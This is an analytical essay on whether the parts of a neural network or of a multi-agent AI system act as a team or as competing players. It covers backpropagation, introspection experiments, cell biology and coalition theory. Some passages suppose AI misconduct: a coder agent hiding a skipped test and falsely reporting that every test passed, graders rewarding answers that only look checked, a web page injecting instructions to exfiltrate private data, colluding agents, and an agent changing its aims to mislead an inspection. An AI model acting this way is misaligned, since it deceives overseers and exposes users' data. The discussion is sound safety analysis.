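Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a single number, the *loss*. For a language model, the loss at first measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Developers often add a term to the loss that spreads the work among experts, but no head or expert has a separate score to improve at the others' expense.

The parts therefore seem to face a team problem, as the forgetful driver's two selves did. In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner looked for the best rule for each team member to follow, given what that member can see. In such problems, limited information leads to poor coordination rather than cheating.

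Suppose two heads look for the same fact in a text. If the fact is there, their contributions should add up to 1, and the loss is the square of the error. Each head finds the fact 80% of the time, independently of the other, and neither ever finds it when it isn't there. If neither can read the other's contribution, the best rule is for each to add 5/9 whenever it finds the fact. Their total is then slightly too high when both find it and much too low when only one does. The average loss when the fact is present is 0.11.

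If the second head is moved to a later layer, it can read what the first one added and contribute 1 only when the first has contributed nothing. The loss then falls to 0.04, all of it from texts in which both heads miss the fact. The missing information had added 0.07 to the loss. Neither head could have reduced the loss by changing its own rule, so no threat would have helped.

A team can also get stuck with a poor combination of rules when its members would gain only by changing together. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* describes a game in which two agents share a reward and each gradually adjusts its own behaviour to increase it. The first agent may avoid a promising branch because the second behaves too randomly there. The second then has no reason to improve, because play never reaches that branch.

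### Credit by calculation

The firms in Green and Porter's cartel could see only a price, so they couldn't tell who had overproduced. Network training avoids this problem with *backpropagation*, which works backwards from the loss to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect it.

Suppose two parts add their contributions to produce an output that should be 10. The first contributes 3 times its weight *w*₁, and the second contributes its weight *w*₂. If *w*₁ is 2 and *w*₂ is 1, the output is 7 and the squared error is 9. At this point, the loss falls by about 6 for each unit of increase in the output. The effect of each weight on the loss is therefore:

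- first part: −6 × 3 = −18
- second part: −6 × 1 = −6

The training program might then raise each weight by 0.01 times the size of its effect, to 2.18 and 1.06. The output rises to 7.6, and the loss falls to 5.76.

Someone who saw only the output of 7 could not tell which part had fallen short. Backpropagation doesn't have to infer this, because it uses a record of every step between the weights and the loss. It also doesn't need the rank conditions that let players assign blame from public signals. If two weights have the same effect, they get the same adjustment.

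The training program changes each weight directly, so it doesn't need the threats that sustain cooperation in a repeated game.

This kind of credit measures the effect of a small change in one weight while all the others stay the same, which can differ greatly from what a group of parts does together. In Wang's experiment, the five heads that researchers would normally identify as responsible for copying accounted for 60.8% of it. Most of the other 25 seemed to do almost nothing individually, but freezing the whole group removed nearly all of the ability.

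### Training as a game

Schuurmans and Zinkevich (2016) showed in *Deep Learning Games* that training a network can be described exactly as a game. Each unit beyond the input is a player that chooses the weights on its incoming connections. All players have the same payoff, the negative of the loss.

The game also has auxiliary players, which replace the curved functions in the network and in the loss with straight lines. Their best choice is the tangent to the curve at the current point. Once they choose it, each unit's payoff is a linear function of its own weights, which makes the unit's best response easy to find. Backpropagation is a way to calculate the auxiliary players' best responses.

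For a network with smooth units and no limits on its weights, the equilibria of this game correspond one-to-one with the *critical points* of training. A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. It may be the best possible setting or a mediocre one where training stalls. The parts of a network can therefore be in equilibrium and still coordinate badly, like the two agents who avoid the promising branch.

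The game has little in common with a cartel, because the players that set the weights share the same goal. All players also move once, at the same time, so no one can be punished in a later round. The weight-setting players exist only in a description of training, and they have nothing left to choose once training ends and the weights are fixed. The description is still useful because it suggests new training methods. Schuurmans and Zinkevich borrowed one, regret matching, from game theory and found that it was competitive with standard methods at recognising handwritten digits, while setting many of the weights to zero.

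*The outcomes of generative AI are exactly the Nash equilibria* (2024) describes a network as a game in which each layer is a player with its own objective, roughly to keep its output close to the signal it receives while avoiding certain penalties. For example, a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero behaves like a player that stays as close to its input as it can without going negative. With three or more layers, there may be no single quantity that all the players can be described as improving.

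The two descriptions of networks are compatible. In the second game, a layer achieves its objective just by computing its usual output, so the objective doesn't change what the layer does. A stronger case for separate aims would need evidence that parts of a network favour different outcomes in a way that affects what the model does.

### Could the parts still have different aims?

Parts of a network trained on a single loss may still have different aims, because training rewards them only for what they do on the training data. For example, one group of attention heads might push towards answers that please the user and another towards accurate answers. If pleasing answers were nearly always accurate in training, both groups would reduce the loss, but they would conflict when a user later asked the network to confirm a mistake. Livnat and Pippenger's result about brains suggests that such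 a design might even be the best available to a network of limited size.

These groups would have different aims, but to resemble poker players, they would also have to use their information against each other. For example, the first group might cancel a signal in the stream that the second needed. Training would tend to remove this interference wherever it raised the loss, so it would be most likely to survive in situations unlike the training data. Such interference is possible in principle, but a map of which parts can read information from which others is not evidence that it happens.

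Personas are a more familiar example of conflicting tendencies. The same language model can write as a helpful assistant or as a villain, depending on the prompt. Lee and colleagues use their model of subagents to analyse the "Waluigi effect" and conclude that bringing out a benevolent persona also induces an antagonistic one. For small adjustments, bringing out the antagonistic persona and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more than reinforcing the benevolent one alone.

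Their pooling rule suggests why a counterpart appears. The model's output combines the preferences of all its subagents, so if one moves towards kind answers while the overall output stays the same, the others must move the opposite way. But the same output can be split into subagents in infinitely many ways, so the mathematics doesn't establish that a real network contains these particular subagents.

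Even if personas have opposed aims, they aren't obviously hidden from each other, since they use the same layers and residual stream. They are more like two people arguing over a shared document than poker players with hidden hands.

Reinforcement learning brings back the problem of assigning blame, because a model may write thousands of tokens and then receive a single grade for the result. Backpropagation can still calculate how each weight affected the probability of each token, but not how each token affected the grade, because it has no formula relating the grade to the tokens. After a good grade, the simplest methods make every token in the answer more likely, including any mistakes.

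The position resembles that of the two partners in Radner and colleagues' model, who see only whether their project succeeded. The usual remedy is to compare many attempts. If a bad step lowers the success rate from 60% to 40%, about 50 attempts with the step and 50 without it are enough to distinguish the difference from chance. If it lowers the rate from 50% to 48%, about 5,000 of each are needed, so slightly harmful habits can persist for a long time.

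No weight benefits from undeserved credit, so this is still a shortage of evidence rather than cheating. The more serious danger is that the grade itself may be wrong. If a grader rewards answers that only look well checked, training will strengthen whatever makes them look that way, and the rest of the network has no separate incentive to counteract this.

### What can a model report about its own states?

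If some parts of a model had information that others lacked, some internal states might affect the model's behaviour without reaching the parts that answer questions about the model. Researchers can test for this by changing a model's internal state and asking the model whether it detects a change. Such tests measure whether information reaches the answer, but they don't show whether every part has access to it.

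Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's internal activity in response to a prompt about one word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words to get a representation of the concept. Lindsey then added this representation to the residual stream while asking the model whether it detected an "injected thought" and what the thought was about. To succeed, the model had to report noticing something before it mentioned the word. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and it gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

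Training strongly affects these reports. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that before Gemma 3 27B was trained as an assistant, it reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were some. Another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, first became able to tell the difference when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers removed the part of Gemma's activity most closely linked to refusing requests, it detected many more injections. They suspect that training models to deny having thoughts or internal states also suppresses accurate reports.

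In other experiments, researchers ask the model where the change occurred, which avoids the problem of a tendency to answer yes. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten tokens in three small models. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B.

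| Experiment | Task | Success rate | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | Notice and name a concept | About 20% | 0% false alarms |
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | Notice a concept | 10.8% | 0% false alarms |
| The same, with refusal activity removed | Notice a concept | 63.8% | 7.3% false alarms |
| Zou and colleagues, three models | Pick the altered token | 44%, 54% and 66% | 10% by chance |
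| Rubin and colleagues, OLMo 3 32B | Pick the altered sentence | 89.6% at best | 11.1% by chance |

Rubin and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity, to identify the altered sentence. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model did no better than chance. By the end of this stage, the model had almost caught up. The model's success rate also fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers altered layer 6 instead of layer 0. Even in a network with random weights, a probe located the change 37.2% of the time, so information spreads through the stream without training, but the model has to learn to use it.

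Zou and colleagues found a case that looks more like one part withholding information from another. A few *router heads* help determine which position the model reports, while *gate heads* affect whether it reports any position. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal outputs, the models often reported no change, even though the router heads still carried the change's location. But if training to deny internal states explains such barriers between parts, as Macar and colleagues suspect, they come from training the whole model, not from a part protecting its own interests.

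Some states hardly reach the model's answers. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a representation of pain that changed a model's behaviour and remained detectable where the model formed its answer. The model could learn to name this state without error, but without that training, it reported the state more often than in matched control trials in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

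Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a representation that a model can put into words. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped its representation for that of another item before the model named it. They split each representation into a component closely tied to words the model might later produce and a remainder, and swapped each part separately. Swapping the first component put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, although the first component accounted for only 6–7% of the variation.

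Gurnee and colleagues argue that the small component works as a shared workspace that many parts read. When they suppress this component, the model can still write fluently and do a lot of routine processing, so the remainder is useful even though it hardly affects the model's reports. Similarly, people can't describe the steps behind the Müller-Lyer illusion.

It is less clear that any of these reports amount to introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a model might detect only that something is unusual. The researchers added trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept, with no change to its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often classified these as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, both models still failed to distinguish the two kinds of interference.

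Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this objection. Zou and colleagues' models could not locate random disturbances of the same size as the concepts, so an unusual amount of activity alone was not enough for them to locate a disturbance. But half of Rubin and colleagues' disturbances were random, and OLMo located most of those at the best setting.

A model may also answer yes because the injection makes it more likely to say yes in general. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Lindsey had tested for it in Claude Opus 4.1 by asking unrelated questions, and found no increase in positive answers.

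In other experiments, models can succeed without examining their own internal states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that correctly reported its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its writing is, but a different model could work out the setting from the text alone. Singh and colleagues similarly found that programs given only the input words could match models' predictions about their own internal activity. The best evidence that models have private knowledge of themselves comes from a study by Binder and colleagues, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour.

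The results vary with the model, the layer and the wording of the question. Many come from small or older models, so current models might do better. The results show that information in a network can affect its behaviour without affecting its reports, but not that any part gains from this.

### Separate models that exchange only messages

Private information is much easier to find when a system consists of separate models. Suppose one model plans a program, another writes the code and a third checks it. Each has its own residual stream, and the others have access only to the messages and files it produces. If the coder skips a test, its residual stream may contain that information while nothing the planner can read does.

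Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* for building AI systems this way, with deliberate limits on what each model can observe and do. For example, they would not let an agent that reads private data also browse untrusted websites and send messages freely, because a malicious web page could instruct it to send the data to an attacker. Dividing the work among several agents makes that attack harder, so private information is a safety measure here.

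The same separation creates the problems studied in repeated games. Hyland and colleagues note that different people may own the components and train them for different objectives, and they list collusion and reputation manipulation among the risks. They also warn against giving a coordinating agent access to all information and tools, because this would recreate the single powerful model the design was meant to avoid.

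Mixture-of-experts models differ from systems of separate agents because their experts work on the same stream, and backpropagation adjusts them all to reduce the same loss. Separate agents usually exchange ordinary text, which backpropagation doesn't pass through, so a developer has to use logs and tests to find out which agent caused a failure.

Separate models can still form a team if they share a goal. If a developer gives the planner, coder and checker the same reward for a working program, the coder gains nothing by hiding that it skipped a test, because a missed bug could make the program fail. A coder rewarded for finishing quickly does gain by hiding this, so its claim that every test passed is no longer good evidence.

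## Does sharing information turn a collection of parts into one agent?

If the planner could read the coder's internal state, the coder could not hide that it had skipped a test. This suggests a general argument that parts become one agent when they share enough information. It has four premises:

1. Parts that share their internal states can't hide deviations from one another.
2. Parts that can't hide deviations can sustain cooperation cheaply.
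3. Parts that share enough can no longer tell whose information is whose.
4. Parts that can't tell this have no separate interests to serve.

The first premise assumes that the parts can interpret the information they share. The experiments on altered activity in language models show that a network can contain information before learning to use it.

The theory of repeated games supports the second premise for patient agents. Two agents using the two-state machine get 0.875 each when their private verdicts are 90% accurate, compared with 1 each when they see every choice. Impatient agents defect even when they see every choice.

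### Cells that share their contents

The third and fourth premises draw on the work of Michael Levin, a biologist who studies how cells cooperate to build bodies. Gap junctions are channels that connect the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), which Levin co-wrote, gives the example of an injury that causes a surge of calcium in one cell. When the calcium spreads through gap junctions, nothing marks where it came from, so a neighbouring cell can't tell the signal from one of its own. In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin calls this an "owner wiping property" and argues that it partly erases the cells' individual identities.

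Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, concludes that the cells of a body are just as selfish as free-living cells but serve a larger self. Levin defines a self by the goals it can pursue, and sets its boundary at the most distant events, in space and time, that it can measure and try to affect. A single cell can pursue its own growth, while a connected group can pursue a goal that no single cell could represent, such as a limb of the right length.

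One experiment Levin relies on uses planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* describes how researchers disturbed either the gap junctions or the ion channels that set the cells' voltages, and some fragments grew a head at each end. When the researchers cut these worms again in plain water, the pieces kept growing two heads, although their genes were normal. A different electrical disturbance restored the usual shape. Researchers could also change the voltage pattern of a one-headed worm, which looked normal until they cut it and then regrew with two heads.

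This is good evidence that the tissue stores a body plan outside its genes and that electrical connections between cells help maintain that plan. But the cells of a two-headed worm cooperate as well as those of an ordinary one, so this isn't evidence that the connections removed a conflict of interest.

Cancer is a closer test, since tumour cells multiply at the body's expense. Levin argues that a cell cut off from its neighbours' signals goes back to treating the rest of the body as its environment. In genetically normal tadpoles, changing the voltage of one group of cells made pigment cells spread like a cancer. Changing the voltage in the opposite direction stopped human cancer genes from producing tumours. But voltage also affects which genes a cell uses, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of shared information.

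Body cells have other reasons to cooperate. They descend from a single fertilised egg, so they share nearly all their genes, and most can't outlive the body. Even so, *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (2022) notes that the incentives of cells, and even of replicating units inside cells, can differ from those of the group around them. Levin also accepts that parts of one body can work against each other.

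The fourth premise is therefore the weakest. A cell that divides faster leaves more descendants, so natural selection can favour it even if it can't tell its own signals from its neighbours'. Training could favour part of an AI system in the same way.

Doctor and colleagues add that a connected cell can't injure its neighbour without suffering the same effects within seconds. This is a better reason to expect cooperation, but it depends on shared consequences. Calcium carries information about an injury and also changes the cell it enters, but an agent that reads another agent's log learns about the other's losses without suffering them.

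### Four combinations of information and aims

Information and aims can vary separately, which gives four cases:

| | Shared aims | Conflicting aims |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared information** | The parts may still settle on a poor plan | The parts still defect if they meet only once |
| **Separate information** | The parts make mistakes that none of them wants | The parts can also hide their defections |

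Sharing information doesn't change the payoffs in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Even if two components know everything about each other, including what the other is about to do, each still gets 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by cooperating.

Sharing consequences does. Suppose each component receives a fraction *s* of the other's payoff and keeps 1 − *s* of its own. Its options are then:

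- if the other cooperates: 1 for cooperating, 2 − 3*s* for defecting
- if the other defects: 3*s* − 1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting

When *s* is above 1/3, cooperating is better in both cases, so the components cooperate even if they meet only once and cannot observe each other. When *s* is 1/2, they have identical aims.

Transparency can solve a one-shot dilemma when it is combined with commitment. For example, two computer programs that read each other's code could each follow the rule "cooperate only if the other program is identical to me". A player who replaced one of them with a program that always defects would gain nothing, because the other program would then defect too. This works only because neither program can change its rule after reading the other's code.

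Components with the same aims can still fail if they have different information. Suppose two agents each write half of a program, which works only if both use the correct one of two file formats. Each agent gets its own message about which format is correct, and each message is independently right 90% of the time. If each agent follows its own message, the program works 81% of the time. If they share their messages and agree to follow one of them, it works 90% of the time. Sharing prevents mismatched formats, but the program still fails when the message they follow is wrong.

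Agents that share aims and information may still not act as one agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) describes two agents that each get a payoff of 2 if both choose option 1, a payoff of 1 if both choose option 0, and nothing if their choices differ. If each expects the other to choose option 0, neither gains by switching alone. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose option 1 for both. The pair would do the same if each reasoned that the other would adapt to its choice.

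Information alone can prevent mistakes caused by missing facts and expose cheating. Exposure deters cheating only if the parts will interact again and care enough about the future. Information can't by itself give one part a stake in another's payoff, make a promise binding or settle which of several plans to follow.

### When can one agent stand in for a group?

Jørgensen and colleagues propose that a group counts as a collective agent if a simpler model, with one rational decision-maker in place of the members, correctly predicts the group's behaviour. This test doesn't depend on what the members know.

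After any intervention that has a counterpart in both models, such as changing the reward for an action, the simpler model must give the same probabilities as the detailed one. The single decision-maker must also maximise some utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. Any behaviour maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, so Jørgensen and colleagues also require the decision-maker's behaviour to respond to changes in its circumstances.

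Jørgensen and colleagues apply the test to an *actor-critic* system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Neither part is designed to maximise the reward on its own. Suppose the first action has a 30% chance of earning a reward of 1, and the second has a 60% chance. An accurate critic predicts 0.3 and 0.6, so the actor chooses the second. If the first action's chance rises to 90%, the critic's prediction rises to 0.9 and the actor switches to the first. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a single agent that maximises the reward is a valid model of the pair. The two parts act as one agent, even though their aims differ, because the actor bases its choices on the critic's accurate predictions.

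They also prove that a group can't be a collective agent that responds to its circumstances if its members would follow the same rules whatever happened elsewhere in the system. The proof assumes that the simpler model keeps all the detail about the inputs to the group's decision. The attention heads of a trained network follow fixed rules in this sense, unless the model also includes the training that would have given them different rules in a different environment.

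Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries to test how well each country could be modelled as one agent. The citizens benefit from their own country's pollution but suffer from the world total, and each country votes on how much to allow. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and trained a program to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. The table compares the program's average errors with those from assuming nothing would change.

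| Voting rule | Error, each country as one agent | Error, assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Payments make honest voting the best choice | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The same citizens therefore look like one agent under some voting rules but not others. Under the median rule, citizens need to share only their votes. The third result is harder to interpret, because no model could predict which citizen would be drawn. The simulation also assumed that a country's utility function has the same form as a citizen's, which Jørgensen and colleagues accept is unrealistic for some voting rules.

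### When does every member gain from pooling?

A group can act as one agent even if some members would be better off outside it. Lee and colleagues therefore ask when every member gains from being in the group. Their model represents each member as a probability distribution over outcomes, and a member values an outcome more if its own distribution makes that outcome more likely. A member gains if outcomes drawn from the group's distribution are worth more to it, on average, than outcomes drawn from its own.

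With two outcomes, a member gains only if the group assigns a higher probability to the member's favourite outcome than the member does. But the group's probability always lies between those of its members. If one member assigns an outcome 90% and another assigns it 70%, pooling them equally gives 82%, so the second member gains and the first loses. If the members have different favourites, both lose.

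With three or more outcomes, members can share a favourite and disagree about the rest. Lee and colleagues use a geometric mean, which lowers the probability of outcomes on which members disagree and leaves more for the favourite. Both members therefore gained in the earlier example, where they shared a 90% favourite. An ordinary average would leave the favourite at 90% and split the rest equally, which would lower the value to each member from −0.386 to −0.403. Lee and colleagues compare ordinary averaging to choosing one member at random as dictator, and prove that such averaging can never benefit some members without harming others.

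Some groups can't benefit all their members, no matter how they weight them. A member may gain while one of its own subagents loses, so a bargain at one level doesn't guarantee a bargain at the level below. But if a distribution comes from a group in which every member gains, any sufficiently similar distribution can too.

The definition of a gain is debatable. A member that gives its favourite outcome a 90% probability would value a group that always chose that outcome more than a group that chose it 90% of the time. This makes sense if the probabilities represent desires, but if they represent beliefs, the definition rewards the group for being more certain than its evidence justifies.

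### Finding groups from their internal states

If sharing information binds parts together, we should be able to tell from their internal states which parts form a group. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (Berg, Schneider and Bailey, 2026) looks for such groups using *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero for two unrelated coin tosses and one bit for two fair coins that always match. Berg and colleagues estimate the mutual information between the internal states of each pair of agents. They then split the agents in two so that as little of it as possible lies between the two sides, relative to the total on each side. The same method can split each side again.

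The method was tested on 12 small networks in three groups of four, each containing two pairs. The networks earned rewards for choosing the same actions as their partners. The first split kept every group intact in four of five runs, and later splits recovered all six pairs in all five. When two networks swapped groups during training, rewards dipped and then recovered, but the networks' internal states showed the new groups.

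A control experiment trained each agent separately to copy its group's fixed rule. Agents in the same group chose the same action 98.4% of the time when they had the same input, so sorting them by behaviour produced three apparent coalitions. The agents' internal states showed these groups when all the agents received the same input, but not when each received its own random input.

This control also raises a doubt about the main experiment. In that experiment, agents in the same group received the same target as part of their input, and partners in a pair shared a second target. These shared inputs could make the agents' internal states similar even if they had learned nothing about each other. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information can't distinguish interaction from a common input, and recommend using the method to find cases that need closer inspection.

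They also applied it to a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, that was processing a text about four people. The model's internal states at the people's names reflected the teams in the text. When the text called two people a team but described one of them working with somebody else, the states matched the team label rather than the described behavior. However, these states were one model's representations of four characters, not the states of four separate agents.

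David Krakauer and colleagues use mutual information for a more general purpose in *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2020). They define an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. One of their measures is the mutual information between a system's current state and its next state. Another subtracts the part of that information that the environment already explains. A weathervane in a steady wind scores highly on the first measure because its current direction predicts its direction a minute later. It scores close to zero on the second because the wind alone predicts that later direction just as well.

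This approach can identify individuals without a skin or a cell wall, such as colonies, and allows individuality to be a matter of degree. But it doesn't measure whether the parts have the same goals. Two rival firms that have watched each other's prices for years may have a lot of mutual information while still trying to drive each other out of business.

### Consistent members, inconsistent group

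A single agent's judgements should also fit together. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in 2002 that a group's judgements may not, even if every member's do. Suppose three agents will release a program only if it is both safe and legal:

| | Safe? | Legal? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Agent B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Agent C** | No | Yes | No |
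| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority holds that the program is safe, that it is legal and that they shouldn't release it. List and Pettit proved that no voting method can guarantee complete and consistent judgements on connected questions like these if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, treats all agents alike and decides each question in the same way from the agents' answers to that question alone.

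Telling each other their votes would not help the agents, but sharing the evidence behind those votes might help if it led them to agree. If they still disagreed, they could vote only on safety and legality and let those answers determine whether to release the program. They would then release it even though two of the three opposed doing so. List and Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group with consistent judgements can be an agent in its own right, with views that differ from those of most of its members.

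### What integration can cost

Agreement is less valuable when the parts reach it by copying each other. Suppose two agents check a program, and each independently misses 10% of the bugs. Together they miss 1%. If the second agent adopts the first one's verdict, they miss 10%. If it does so half the time, they miss 5.5%. Sharing everything may therefore make agents less accurate even as it makes them more united.

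Sharing information can also weaken incentives when the parts rely on delayed reviews, because a part that sees the evidence before the review knows when it can safely slack.

Levin recognises a similar cost in biology. Cells must share enough information to bind into a larger self, but if they share too much, they become a "homogenous soup" in which the parts no longer do different jobs. Cells can control what they share by opening and closing their gap junctions. The designer of an AI team could similarly let a tester read the code but not the coder's opinion of it.

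### Does a coalition have to become a single maximiser?

Even parts that unite may not have a single utility function. Richard Ngo, who proposed treating agents as coalitions, argues that a weighted sum of the members' interests leaves out something they care about. Suppose two agents share ten hours of computing time, and each values every hour equally. If the sum gives the first agent's interests slightly more weight, that agent gets all ten hours. If the weights are equal, every division is equally good, and a tiny incentive could shift all ten hours to either agent. The agents might prefer a coalition that values fairness between them, which a weighted sum can't express.

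The opposing argument is that agents would abandon any plan if another were better for both. If they can choose between plans at random, any plan they would keep maximises some weighted sum of their payoffs. Agents that bargain well should therefore act like a single maximiser, with weights that reflect their bargaining power. The unfair division also disappears if each extra hour is worth less than the one before. For example, if *h* hours are worth √*h* to each agent, equal weights give them five hours each.

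Ngo replies that this assumes the agents can merge in any way they like. In practice, one of them might have to control every decision to keep the plan consistent, and the other would have to trust it to keep serving both. The agents may each prefer to retain some power and accept some waste, as democracies do.

Better information could make a full merger safer. If the agents could verify each other's aims and jointly supervise the construction of a successor, neither would have to rely on the other's claims. But each would still gain from exaggerating its need for the computing time. An agent might even change its aims before the merger so that it really had the need it claimed, and an accurate inspection would then confirm that need.
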